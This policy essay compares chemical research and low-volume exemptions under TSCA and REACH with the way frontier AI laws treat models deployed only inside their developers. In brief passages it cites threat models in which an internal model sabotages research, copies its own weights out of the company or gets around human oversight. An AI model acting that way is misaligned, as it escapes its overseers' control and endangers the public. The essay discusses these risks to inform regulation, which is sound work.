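# Chemical research exemptions as a model for governing AI systems used only inside their developers

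## AI systems that stay inside the company, and how new chemicals are regulated

A research exemption in chemical law lets a company make a new substance for experiments without the government review required before ordinary manufacture. In the United States, the exemption is part of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers. The European Union has similar exemptions under REACH, its main regulation on chemicals. Chemists usually have to make a substance before anyone can learn much about it, so a law that required review of every new substance first would block the research that produces this knowledge. According to *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017), a short guide from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), the EU grants its exemptions to encourage research companies to innovate.

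Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often use a new system internally before giving outsiders access, and they never release some versions. Many of their legal duties begin only at release. An internal-use carve-out is a legal provision that exempts an internal system from some or all of those duties. Chemical regulators have for decades applied a similar exemption, with conditions, to work that stays in the laboratory.

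### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The system includes the trained model and the prompts and databases around it, which affect what the model can do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same definition and distinguishes internal deployment from development and release. During development, people are still building the system and it does no real work. Release, or external deployment, gives customers or the public access. An internally deployed system is already doing useful work, but only for the company that made it.

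Suppose a model finishes training in March. In April the company's engineers start using it to fix bugs and run experiments, and in September customers can subscribe to it. The period from April to September is internal deployment. The September date is easy to establish, but the April date is much harder, because engineers can move gradually from trying a model to relying on it daily, without any moment that someone would naturally call "deployment". The company may also never release the model. Stix and colleagues expect that a growing number of advanced systems will only ever be used inside the companies that develop them.

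Some versions of AI models already stay inside the company that developed them. Frontier developers often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because nobody has trained them to refuse dangerous ones. Customers get a version of the same model with the refusals added, while the helpful-only version stays in-house, where researchers find it more useful.

On 15 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over cybersecurity incidents. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet weighed these allegations. The complaint concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models, a stage that duties triggered by release tend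 to miss.

### Why an internal system can matter more than a released one

Testing before sale catches most problems with products such as cars and toys, because a bad design mainly endangers the people who buy them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, grants that the same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. But it argues that a company can endanger outsiders merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Thieves may steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees may misuse the model. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company's computers. Ending internal use removes the last two dangers, but thieves could still steal the weights.

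Kwon and Casper add reasons why the internal version of a model may be riskier than the version on sale, even though both come from the same training run. One is the thinner safeguards already described. These can be sensible because the company controls the environment and knows its users, so it can accept risks with its own staff that it would not accept with anonymous strangers. That reasoning works best when the danger comes from the user. It is much weaker when a model misbehaves on its own or an employee means harm.

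Internal systems can also have broader permissions than those customers use. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but an internal research system may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, sometimes with little human oversight. Employees may also be able to rewrite its standing instructions, so one person with the right access could make it cause harm, deliberately or through a careless prompt.

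What the company uses the system for also matters. Some uses are ordinary business with unusually sensitive material, such as studying detailed records of user behaviour to make a product more engaging. The use with the most far-reaching effects is AI research itself. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has described its model Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman of OpenAI has set March 2028 as the target for a "true automated AI researcher". If a model helps to build its successor, the successor may inherit its flaws, and the public eventually receives a product shaped by a system it never saw. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of release for this reason, and a regulator who waits for the released model will be examining it after many of the important choices have been made.

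Outsiders also learn far less about an internal system than about a product on sale. Users complain about a product, academics test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the company wants them to. None of this happens with an internal system, so most of what the public knows about it is what the developer chooses to disclose.

The account of safeguards and permissions describes practices that companies follow today, but there is much less evidence on how carefully they manage those practices. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies use internal systems with little scrutiny, though they acknowledge that they found no public evidence either way. This lack of evidence does not show that companies are careless, but it makes their claims of careful management hard for outsiders to check.

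### Three laws on frontier AI

The EU AI Act covers companies that supply AI systems or general-purpose models in Europe, and places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published a few weeks earlier, details how its signatories are to meet those duties. Describing the law as of January 2026, Kwon and Casper think it would reach most models in internal use, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use", but that reading is still untested.

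California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), lists the main duties as publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. The framework must also address catastrophic risk from internal use. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California’s SB 53*, singles out this requirement as widening what companies have to do.

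New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The laws still differ, as the law firm Davis Polk explains in *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services.

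Both state laws depend on how they define "deploy". The RAISE amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to have the third party help develop or evaluate it. The public transparency report is due on deployment, so a model that never leaves the company doesn't need one, even though the law has no separate exemption for internal use.

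The carve-out is only partial. Large developers must still send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and explain in their published frameworks how they manage that risk. California has nearly identical provisions. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a fuller carve-out. It would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore ignore the disclosure requirement for years without violating the ban, as long as it released nothing.

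Congress may yet displace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Both are still proposals, and the states have continued to act. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York has opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

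### What a company must do before making a new chemical

American chemical law applies earlier in a product's life. EPA's TSCA Inventory lists the substances that companies make or process in the United States. EPA compiled the first version in 1977 and has added to it since. A substance counts as new if it is not on the list and no exemption covers it. A company that wants to make or import a new substance for commercial purposes must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand.

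*The Toxic Substances Control Act Frequently Asked Questions*, by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, describes what goes in the notice. The company identifies itself and the substance, then reports how much it plans to make, what the substance is for, who will come into contact with it and what happens to it in the environment. It must also submit any health and safety data it already has, but unlike a company seeking drug approval, it does not have to run new tests. EPA estimates the risk from this information and can ask for more.

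If EPA has too little information to judge the risk, and the substance may be dangerous or will reach people or the environment in large amounts, EPA can restrict or ban the substance while the company gathers more. EPA can also restrict or ban a substance if it concludes that the substance presents an unreasonable risk. Otherwise the company may go ahead. Within 30 days of first making or importing the substance, the company files a second notice. EPA then adds the substance to the Inventory, and it is no longer considered new.

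Under REACH, a company must register a substance with ECHA only if it makes or imports a tonne or more of it in a year. A European laboratory making a few kilograms of a new substance therefore does not have to register it. An American company making the same amount for commercial purposes needs either a premanufacture notice or an exemption, because TSCA sets no general minimum quantity for requiring the notice.

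Four exemptions from these default rules matter most for the comparison with AI, and they differ in how much a company must tell the regulator before work begins.

| Exemption | What it covers | What the company must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Research (TSCA) | Small quantities made solely for research and development | Nothing: it decides for itself that it qualifies |
| Test marketing (TSCA) | New chemicals made for a market trial | Apply to EPA and wait for approval |
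| Low volume (TSCA) | New chemicals made at 10,000 kg a year or less | Apply to EPA and wait for approval, after a short review |
| PPORD (REACH) | A tonne or more a year, used to develop products or processes | Notify ECHA, pay a fee and wait up to two weeks unless ECHA objects |

A notification for product and process orientated research and development (PPORD) exempts a substance from registration for five years. ECHA can extend that period or attach conditions, such as keeping the substance away from the general public.

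The research exemption is the loosest of the four. Lawyers call it self-executing, meaning that a company decides for itself that it qualifies and tells nobody. EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* says the company bears the full burden of proving eligibility and should be ready to justify its claim in detail. The company may sell the substance to others for their own research, but it may not distribute it to consumers, and it must file a notice before it begins ordinary commercial distribution.

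Stix and colleagues also looked to new chemicals, among other industries, for lessons on internal deployment. Another difference is when each duty begins, though this is an inference from the wording of the laws and not a point these sources make. TSCA's main duty applies inside the factory, before anyone has sold anything, so research needs an exemption. A duty that begins at release excludes internal AI use from the start, so the developer has no exemption to claim or justify. On this reading, even under the loosest chemical exemption, a company must have a reason ready if the regulator asks, while a release-based AI duty has no such requirement for internal use.

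Chemicals and AI models differ in ways that limit the comparison. TSCA defines a chemical substance by its fixed molecular identity, whereas a developer can retrain an internal model every week without renaming it. Unlike a solvent, an internal model can also help design its successor. Still, regulators in both fields have to decide how far to trust a company's own description of work they cannot see, and what a company may do unseen because it calls the work research or keeps it on its own premises.

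## What counts as research

The TSCA research exemption covers only substances made solely for research and development, a term that includes much more than work at a laboratory bench. AI laws need a similar boundary, and legislators have so far drawn it in several different places.

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a frontier developer has trained a model that it does not plan to release. The model writes code that goes directly into software used by paying customers. It also designs and runs training experiments for its own successor. The company calls all of this research because research is its business.

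### The American test for chemicals

TSCA exempts small quantities of a substance made solely for scientific experimentation, analysis or chemical research, including research "for the development of a product". A company that hopes to sell the substance can therefore claim the exemption, provided it is really investigating something. EPA says legitimate research generally includes "specific monitored tests undertaken as part of a planned program of activity".

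When EPA published its rule on the exemption in the Federal Register (1986), it explained that such tests may examine a substance's physical and chemical properties, how to produce it, or how well it performs. A technically qualified individual, meaning someone whose training or experience equips them to understand the risks, must use the substance or supervise its use, monitor the tests and assess the results.

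Research can happen almost anywhere. Under EPA's *New Chemical Information Bulletin* (1986), a full-scale commercial production run can count if the company wants to learn whether ordinary equipment can make the substance, or what yield a new process gives. Testing whether a dye fades or how long a catalyst lasts also counts. General distribution to consumers does not, although consumer panels that test how a product performs can. A company that runs a panel must warn the panellists of the risks and protect them as well as it would protect laboratory workers. EPA encouraged companies to check with the agency whether their panels complied.

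The substance does not have to be the thing under study, whether the company uses it or sells it to other researchers. A reagent used in an experiment on something else qualifies, and so does an intermediate, a substance made only as a step towards another one. For pesticides, EPA tied the intermediate's status to that of the final product. If the company makes the pesticide only for research, the intermediate is exempt. Once the pesticide has gone beyond research, the intermediate needs a premanufacture notice, unless it is itself the subject of research.

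But the word "solely" narrows the exemption. Under the 1986 rule, a substance loses the exemption if any amount of it goes to a commercial purpose other than research. The exceptions are narrow and mainly cover finished articles and traces that remain as an impurity in another product. Separate rules apply to leftover stock.

TSCA does not cover software, so it applies to the unreleased model only by analogy. Using the model in experiments for the successor would probably count as research, even though the successor will be a product, because the company is using the model like a reagent, to study something else. Using it to write production code would not count, because the code goes to customers and the engineers can ship it without running an experiment. Because any non-research use ends the exemption, the model would lose it for the experiments too.

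The developer has one decent answer, which is that the production code is the output of a trial of the model's coding ability. Chemical companies can make a similar argument. When a chemist tests a new catalyst, traces of it can end up in the batch it helped to make, and a chemical company may sell that batch if the chemical is already on the TSCA Inventory and the batch came out of legitimate research. The developer's argument is convincing for a trial with a plan, a measurement and an end date, but much less so for a model that engineers have used every working day for five months.

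### Market trials and university research

A company may also distribute a substance to find out whether customers will buy it. EPA calls this test marketing and requires separate permission for it. The company must tell EPA in advance how much it will distribute, to how many potential customers and for how long, and show that the trial presents no unreasonable risk. EPA then has 45 days to decide. Some companies had filed these applications together with premanufacture notices for the same substance, and EPA worried that they were trying to get a 90-day review in half the time. It warned that it would deny an application if it found that the company was not planning a genuine market trial.

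Research differs from test marketing in what the company hopes to learn. A field trial of a new pesticide can be research if it measures whether the pesticide works, but not if the company wants to find out whether farmers will accept it or whether it will make money. The nearest AI equivalent, though a loose one, is a preview for a few dozen chosen customers. The preview resembles research if the developer is measuring how often the model fails, and test marketing if the developer is trying out a price.

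EPA's rule also excludes non-commercial research by universities, government bodies and independent non-profit organisations from the premanufacture system, so this research does not have to meet even the conditions of the exemption. Companies pay for some university research, and EPA classifies it by the terms of the funding. According to the Federal Register notice, research is commercial if a company funds a university under a contract that leaves the company with the patent rights or trade secrets. It is non-commercial if the company makes an outright gift, with no limits on how the university spends the money or uses the findings.

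By that standard, everything the unreleased model does is commercial. The experiments would still be commercial if the developer moved them to a university under the first kind of contract. They would also be commercial if a non-profit organisation did them and the successor was eventually for sale.

### The two European categories

REACH divides research into two categories. The first, scientific research and development, means experimentation, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development* (2017) describes "controlled conditions" as measures that minimise or control people's exposure to the substance and its release into the environment, such as restricting access to qualified staff and collecting the waste. The one-tonne limit applies to the whole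 legal entity, so a company cannot raise it by opening more laboratories.

PPORD, the other category, covers the use of pilot plants or production trials to develop the manufacturing process for a product or substance, or to test its possible uses. It has no fixed upper limit on quantity. ECHA interprets the category very broadly, so improving the efficiency of an industrial plant can count, even in full-scale production. The substance may go only to customers named in the notification, and never to the general public, inside or outside the EU.

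Neither scientific research nor PPORD requires registration, but scientific research is also exempt from authorisation and restriction, the parts of REACH that control particularly worrying substances. PPORD is exempt from those controls only where the rule for a particular substance exempts it.

The division between the categories depends in large part on quantity, although their names suggest a division by purpose, between pure science and product development. According to the European Chemicals Agency, work that would otherwise be PPORD also counts as scientific research if it involves less than one tonne of the substance a year. A chemist developing a commercial glue with 50 kilograms of a new substance is therefore doing scientific research under REACH, if the conditions are controlled.

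The successor experiments would easily fit PPORD. Trials of code that makes the developer's own computing cluster run faster might also fit, since they resemble work to make a chemical plant more efficient. Code for the customers' product would fit only if the company was running a genuine trial. It is impossible to say whether any of this could also be scientific research, because that category is limited by tonnage and AI has no agreed equivalent measure.

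### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The scope of these exclusions therefore depends largely on the meaning of "putting into service", which under Article 3(11) includes supplying a system for the company's own use, provided that use is "in the Union".

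Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, argues that these provisions apply in sequence. Article 2(8) exempts a system's development before anyone uses it, though it is unclear whether the exemption covers every stage of training. When staff start using the system for its intended purpose, the company has put it into service and the Act applies, unless Article 2(6) excludes the system. Pistillo also identifies ways the Act could reach a system that runs abroad. Staff in a European office might count as "deployers" if they use the system, and the Act might apply even if they use only its output. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, still calls the whole matter an open question.

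The Act covers AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but it covers general-purpose models only if a company places them on the market. A developer could object that a model nobody outside the company can use has never been placed on the market.

Under Recital 97, part of the preamble that explains the Act, a company's own model counts as placed on the market if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent is such a system, since it combines a model with tools and permissions. Pistillo finds this reading more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to cover any business use, which would leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service". The memorandum also argues that if internal general-purpose models fell outside the Act, the Act would cover internal systems built on narrower,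 less capable models but miss the ones most likely to cause serious harm.

In the text of the recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

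Those two sentences allow at least two readings. Under the first, "always" allows no exceptions, so frontier models that pose systemic risk can never benefit from the exception for internal processes. Under the second, no obligation is "relevant" until a model has reached the market, so a purely internal model remains exempt from them however dangerous it is. The first reading gives more effect to the sentence containing "always". The second relies on the articles, which a recital can help to interpret but cannot override.

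The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as placed on the market even when a company uses it only internally, if it is used for processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect people's rights in the EU. The law firm Freshfields, taking its examples from the Commission's guidelines, lists such internal use alongside more obvious forms of release, such as mobile apps and cloud services.

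Writing production code is probably enough to take the unreleased model outside the exception for internal processes. Customers are paying for software that the model helps to write, so the company would struggle to call that process inessential, at least once it depends on the model to keep the product running. The experiments are harder to classify, because today's product would work without them but the next one might depend on them. A developer that used the model only for experiments could make a reasonable case under the exception, unless the sentence about systemic risk rules it out. All of this assumes that the model is in use "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that the meaning of those words is also unclear.

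The company has a weaker claim to exemption under Article 2(6). A general-purpose model is not "specifically" developed for science, and science is not its "sole" purpose if it also writes production code. Kwon and Casper also conclude that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify.

The difficult case is a model trained only for AI research. The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Drawing on REACH, Pistillo suggests distinguishing the two by scale and purpose. Scientific research would then include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the failure under controlled conditions. It would also include models built to help researchers understand how neural networks compute. OpenAI, for instance, trained models similar to the old GPT-2 with most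 of their weights forced to zero, which made their workings easier to understand. Research on training methods that fix weaknesses in current products, or on using graphics chips more efficiently, would be product-oriented.

The examples are sensible, but REACH supports them less well than it seems to. Scale is a poor guide on its own, as the memorandum acknowledges, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but is not product development. Purpose is also unclear, because a new learning method can begin as basic science and become central to the next commercial model. The memorandum does not mention that REACH counts product development below one tonne as scientific research, so copying the REACH definition faithfully would exempt small-scale product work. The case for excluding such work from Article 2(6) therefore has to rest on Recital 25, with REACH as an illustration.

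The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, describes scientific research as including technological development, applied research and privately funded research. If the Commission adopted that description, much more of a developer's internal work could count as scientific research, though the exemption's words "specifically" and "sole" would still exclude a model that also had other uses.

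### The American AI laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set requirements based on how much a company uses a model, regardless of whether the use is research. A large developer must review its risk assessments as part of deciding to release a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". Neither statute defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper suggest it could refer to how long or how heavily staff use the model, how deeply they have connected it to other systems, or how far the company relies on its output.

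On most of those measures, the unreleased model is in extensive use. It is less clear whether its use was extensive in earlier weeks, when perhaps a dozen researchers were trying it on real code and a few had begun to depend on it. The phrase does not settle whether the review was due by then, and the company makes the first judgement. The framework and summary duties described earlier do not depend on the word, and the framework must also address the risk that a model gets around human oversight. RAISE also applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

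The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act defines deployment most clearly but also most narrowly, counting a system as deployed only once it has left the developer's custody. By that test, the unreleased model has not been deployed, even though customers are using code it wrote. The bill defines developers more broadly, as those who develop advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and Kwon and Casper think a company automating its own research would arguably qualify. The bill's disclosure duty would then apply to the company, but the deployment ban would not. Applied to chemicals, the custody test would let a factory use a new substance indefinitely and sell everything it made with it, as long as the substance itself never left the site.

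Kwon and Casper group these problems as "scope ambiguity", the first of three gaps they find in laws on frontier AI. A research exemption may have unclear limits, a definition of deployment may omit internal use, or a company may be able to set its own thresholds. They trace the problem to an assumption that companies develop a product first and deploy it afterwards. A company that uses a model to help build its successor is developing and deploying at the same time.

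### Does a research company's business make the use research?

The company's argument is stronger than it first seems. TSCA and REACH both count product development as research. TSCA's exemption also covers the tools of research, and PPORD can include improving how a plant runs. A developer whose main product is new models could reasonably compare an internal model to a reagent and its computing cluster to a pilot plant.

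EPA has accepted a version of the argument. The agency wanted to spare pesticide researchers the conditions of the TSCA exemption, partly because a different law covers finished pesticides. But when chemists first make a substance, they may not know whether it will kill any pests. So if a company or laboratory did only pesticide research and marketing, EPA agreed to treat that as evidence that its work was only about pesticides. Companies with wider interests needed other evidence, such as a patent for the substance's use as a pesticide.

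A company's business can therefore be evidence of its purpose, but the pesticide rule gives an AI developer only limited support. The pesticide researchers were going to come under another system of regulation, and they still had to report substantial risks under TSCA in the meantime. An AI developer making the same argument may leave one set of duties without later coming under another. Most frontier developers also sell subscriptions, so they are hard to describe as wholly devoted to research.

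For other substances, the research exemption depends on how the substance is used. A laboratory that made a new coolant for its own air conditioning could hardly claim the exemption, even if all its staff were chemists. The same reasoning suggests that the unreleased model is in operational use, because the company relies on its work, whatever the company calls itself. Kwon and Casper suggest writing this into law, with duties that begin when a system does consequential work, reaches sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would have trouble checking these facts independently. A limit on the total computation a company uses to run the model would be easier to verify, but it might catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

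The reply can go too far, though, because giving a coding model real code to write is a good way to test it. A rule that treated the first attempt as ordinary use would burden genuine experiments, and TSCA's "any amount" rule would do this if it were applied strictly to an AI model.

REACH is less strict, because a company can divide a substance by purpose. If it makes 11 tonnes and uses two for PPORD, the European Chemicals Agency expects it to register the other nine, and the two remain exempt. A developer can't divide a model's weights this way, since the same model can write production code and run an experiment in the same minute. The developer could instead divide access, by giving experiments their own accounts, permissions and logs, and claiming research status only for those. None of these sources proposes this, but it would preserve the useful part of the chemical rule without requiring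 the model itself to be divided.

The supervision requirement is harder to apply to AI. In chemical research, professional researchers have to collect the information and monitor the tests. Unlike a reagent, an unreleased model designs and runs the experiments, and it may well write up the results. If the staff only skim its summaries, no qualified person is really monitoring the work, and even the experiments would have trouble qualifying as research under TSCA.

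## Limits on quantity

The TSCA research exemption covers only "small quantities" of a substance, but EPA's definition of that phrase contains no figure. Other chemical laws set figures in kilograms or tonnes, per company or per country. AI laws also set figures, but for the amount of computation used to train a model, which stays the same however much the developer uses the finished model.

### As much as the research needs

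EPA defines small quantities by their purpose. A company may make only as much of a new substance as its research reasonably needs. The agency reconsidered this definition in the 1980s and kept it because it thought no single figure would suit the variety of research in the chemical industry. According to the Federal Register notice, everyone who commented on the rule agreed.

A chemist measuring a substance's melting point may need less than a gram, while an engineer testing whether an ordinary plant can make it may need several tonnes for a single run. A cap low enough to restrict the chemist would stop the engineer. EPA requires a company that makes more than 100 kg of a research substance in a year to keep extra records, but that threshold does not determine whether the substance is exempt.

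The drawback is that the company judges its own needs. An inspector who suspects that it has made too much has to dispute its research plan, which is harder than weighing the material. The definition still limits quantities somewhat in chemistry, because a chemist's need for material usually runs out. Once the melting point is known, another kilogram adds nothing, and somebody has to pay to store and dispose of it.

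An AI developer's need for its own model may never run out in this way. If a hundred copies are running experiments, another hundred can run the experiments the first hundred had no time for. A developer told to run only as many copies as its research reasonably needs could honestly reply that it needs every copy its chips can support. So this kind of definition, which restrains a chemist a little, would hardly restrain a frontier developer. EPA had a similar problem with engineered microorganisms, which multiply on their own, and eventually abandoned quantity limits for them.

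### A fixed cap for each company

REACH instead sets a numerical threshold for registration of one tonne, which ECHA applies to each legal entity. Both a company and an inspector can check from the company's production records whether it has reached the threshold.

But a cap on each company does not cap the total. Suppose twelve legal entities each make 0.9 tonnes of the same substance in a year:

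12 × 0.9 tonnes = 10.8 tonnes

Twelve companies that each make less of a chemical than the threshold amount do not have to register it, although a single company making 1.1 tonnes would. The twelve could be unrelated, or they could be subsidiaries of one group, because each subsidiary is a separate legal entity. This example shows what the rule permits, but it is not evidence that companies split their production to stay below the threshold. The cost of setting up twelve companies may deter most from doing so.

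The American low-volume exemption also works company by company. EPA created it in 1985 with a limit of 1,000 kg a year and raised the limit to 10,000 kg in 1995. The statute lets EPA exempt a new chemical that it finds "will not present an unreasonable risk", and EPA set both limits itself. The increase was therefore a change in EPA's judgement of how much production it could safely approve after a short review.

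EPA has partly closed the gap that the twelve companies exploit. The current rule, *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year* (in eCFR, the online federal regulations), covers cases where a second company applies to make a substance that already has an exemption. EPA must consider the combined exposure and pollution from both companies' production, and it can approve the second application only if the combined amount presents no unreasonable risk. If the combined amount is the only obstacle, the first company has 21 days to certify that it has started production, or will start within a year of its own review. Otherwise it must give up its exemption, so a company can't block a competitor with an exemption it never uses.

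A regulator that wants to limit the total volume has to find out who is contributing to it. EPA can add the volumes together only because every company has to send it a notice. ECHA gets no registration for amounts below a tonne, so it has much less to add up. The TSCA research exemption has the same problem, because companies apply it to themselves without telling anyone.

The low-volume rule also lets a company bind itself to a lower limit, which could be useful for AI. EPA's risk estimate assumes that the company will make the full 10,000 kg every year. If the company ticks a box committing it to a lower figure, EPA uses that figure instead. To go above it, the company must send a new notice and wait for approval.

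### Ceilings for a whole country

Japan's Chemical Substances Control Law used to cap the national total. A company could make or import a new substance without the usual review if the nationwide amount stayed within one tonne a year. Companies applied to the government each year, and when requests for the same substance exceeded one tonne in total, officials cut the allocations. The twelve companies in the example would have asked for 10.8 tonnes and received one tonne between them, or about 83 kg each. A second tier applied the same system, with a ten-tonne cap, to substances that tests had shown not to accumulate strongly in living things.

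This closed the gap but made planning difficult, because a company could lose most of its allocation when a competitor applied for the same substance. Japan amended the law in 2017, and since 2019 the national ceiling has applied to the amount likely to escape into the environment. Officials estimate this by multiplying the quantity by a factor that depends on how the buyer will use the substance. If 1% of the substance escapes in a particular use, the twelve companies' 10.8 tonnes count as 108 kg, well within the ceiling, so all twelve can go ahead. Each company still has its own limit on the amount it makes or imports.

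The new basis is closer to what the government cares about, since a tonne sealed inside a factory process pollutes less than a tonne sprayed outdoors. But it relies more on guesswork. Officials can check a production figure against the company's accounts, while the escape factor is an estimate that will be wrong if the buyer uses the substance differently than expected.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also sets a national ceiling, which depends on how dangerous the chemicals are. For the chemicals on its strictest list, a country may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time, for all permitted purposes. A facility that makes them for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes generally needs its government's approval and may make up to 10 kg a year. A laboratory making less than 100 grams a year for those purposes does not have to declare its production. The facility limit is a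 thousandth of the American low-volume limit. The national ceiling prevents a country from getting around the facility limit by approving more facilities.

Both systems suit chemicals because a kilogram of a given chemical is much the same whichever factory makes it. Copies of a single AI model are even more alike, but models from different developers vary, so a national ceiling on "AI use" would first need an agreed way to add up use across models.

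### The record on PFAS

The low-volume exemption limits how much of each substance a holder may make, but it doesn't limit how many substances can be exempted. EPA has granted more than 600 of these exemptions for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), according to its *PFAS Low Volume Exemption Stewardship Program* web page, last updated in September 2026. PFAS are fluorinated chemicals used in products such as waterproof coatings, and many of them break down extremely slowly. If 600 holders each made the full 10,000 kg a year, they would produce 6,000 tonnes a year in total. Actual production is probably much lower, since a holder may make far less than its limit or nothing at all.

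EPA was supposed to refuse exemptions for substances that might cause serious harm. But it had only 30 days to review each notice, and a company could start production if the agency had not acted by then, as the 2014 edition of EPA's regulations shows. That remained the rule until January 2025.

Yearly limits are also badly suited to persistent chemicals. A company that makes 10,000 kg a year for 30 years stays within its limit every year but makes a total of 300 tonnes. If the substance lasts for decades, whatever escapes builds up in the environment, whereas only a small part of the total would be there at any one time if it broke down within weeks. EPA cited the persistence of PFAS in its later decisions, though it did not base them on this arithmetic.

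The agency first tried persuasion, asking companies in 2016 to give up 82 exemptions for long-chain PFAS. They withdrew more than half. In April 2021 EPA announced that it generally expected to deny new low-volume notices for PFAS, and that July it invited companies to withdraw all the exemptions they still held. EPA (2021) offered them public recognition, but advised any company that wanted to keep making its substance not to withdraw the exemption until EPA had reviewed a full premanufacture notice, because production would be illegal in the meantime. After a withdrawal, the company and its customers could still use existing stocks.

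Eleven months later, companies had withdrawn fewer than 3% of the exemptions. The Environmental Defense Fund blamed the programme's design, which imposed no consequence on companies that ignored it, and pointed out that EPA had the power to revoke exemptions but had not revoked any for PFAS. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, asked EPA to revoke the exemptions for about 600 PFAS in its *Petition to revoke low-volume and low-release & low-exposure exemptions*.

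By September 2026 the count had reached 58 withdrawals, still less than a tenth of the total. The most recent was in March 2024. At least 35 of the 58 came from two companies, Solvay and Daikin. One of Solvay's withdrawn exemptions had a case number from 1986, so it had apparently lasted about 37 years.

EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (December 2024) made PFAS ineligible for the low-volume exemption from 17 January 2025, and EPA now denies any new PFAS notice for the exemption on receipt. The agency had reviewed eight such notices since 2021 and found all eight ineligible. It argued that it had so little data on most PFAS that staff could rarely conclude within 30 days that one was safe, but stressed that the rule was not a finding that all PFAS are dangerous. The rule also ended automatic approval, for every substance, when EPA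 does not respond to a notice.

The exclusion was still in the regulations in July 2026. It applies only to new notices, so the old exemptions remain in place, though EPA still invites their holders on its web page to withdraw them. The exclusion also does not affect the research exemption, so a company can still make a new PFAS for research without telling EPA, in whatever quantity the research reasonably needs. It can no longer get approval to sell a few kilograms under the low-volume exemption.

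For other substances, activity under the low-volume exemption has increased. In August 2025, EPA announced that it had raised the number of risk assessments it completed under the exemption from 15 to 53 a month (EPA 2025).

The PFAS record suggests two lessons for AI, though the comparison is an inference that none of these documents makes. First, a small quantity is a poor guide to risk when effects accumulate, and the effects of an internal model could accumulate if it helps to train its successors. Second, exemptions are hard to take back. EPA set a limit that seemed modest, learned later that it did not suit PFAS, and has recovered fewer than a tenth of the exemptions by asking. A quantity limit for AI would need either an expiry date or a regulator able and willing to reopen it.

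### What 10^25 and 10^26 measure

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times as high, at 10^26. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach 10^26, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.

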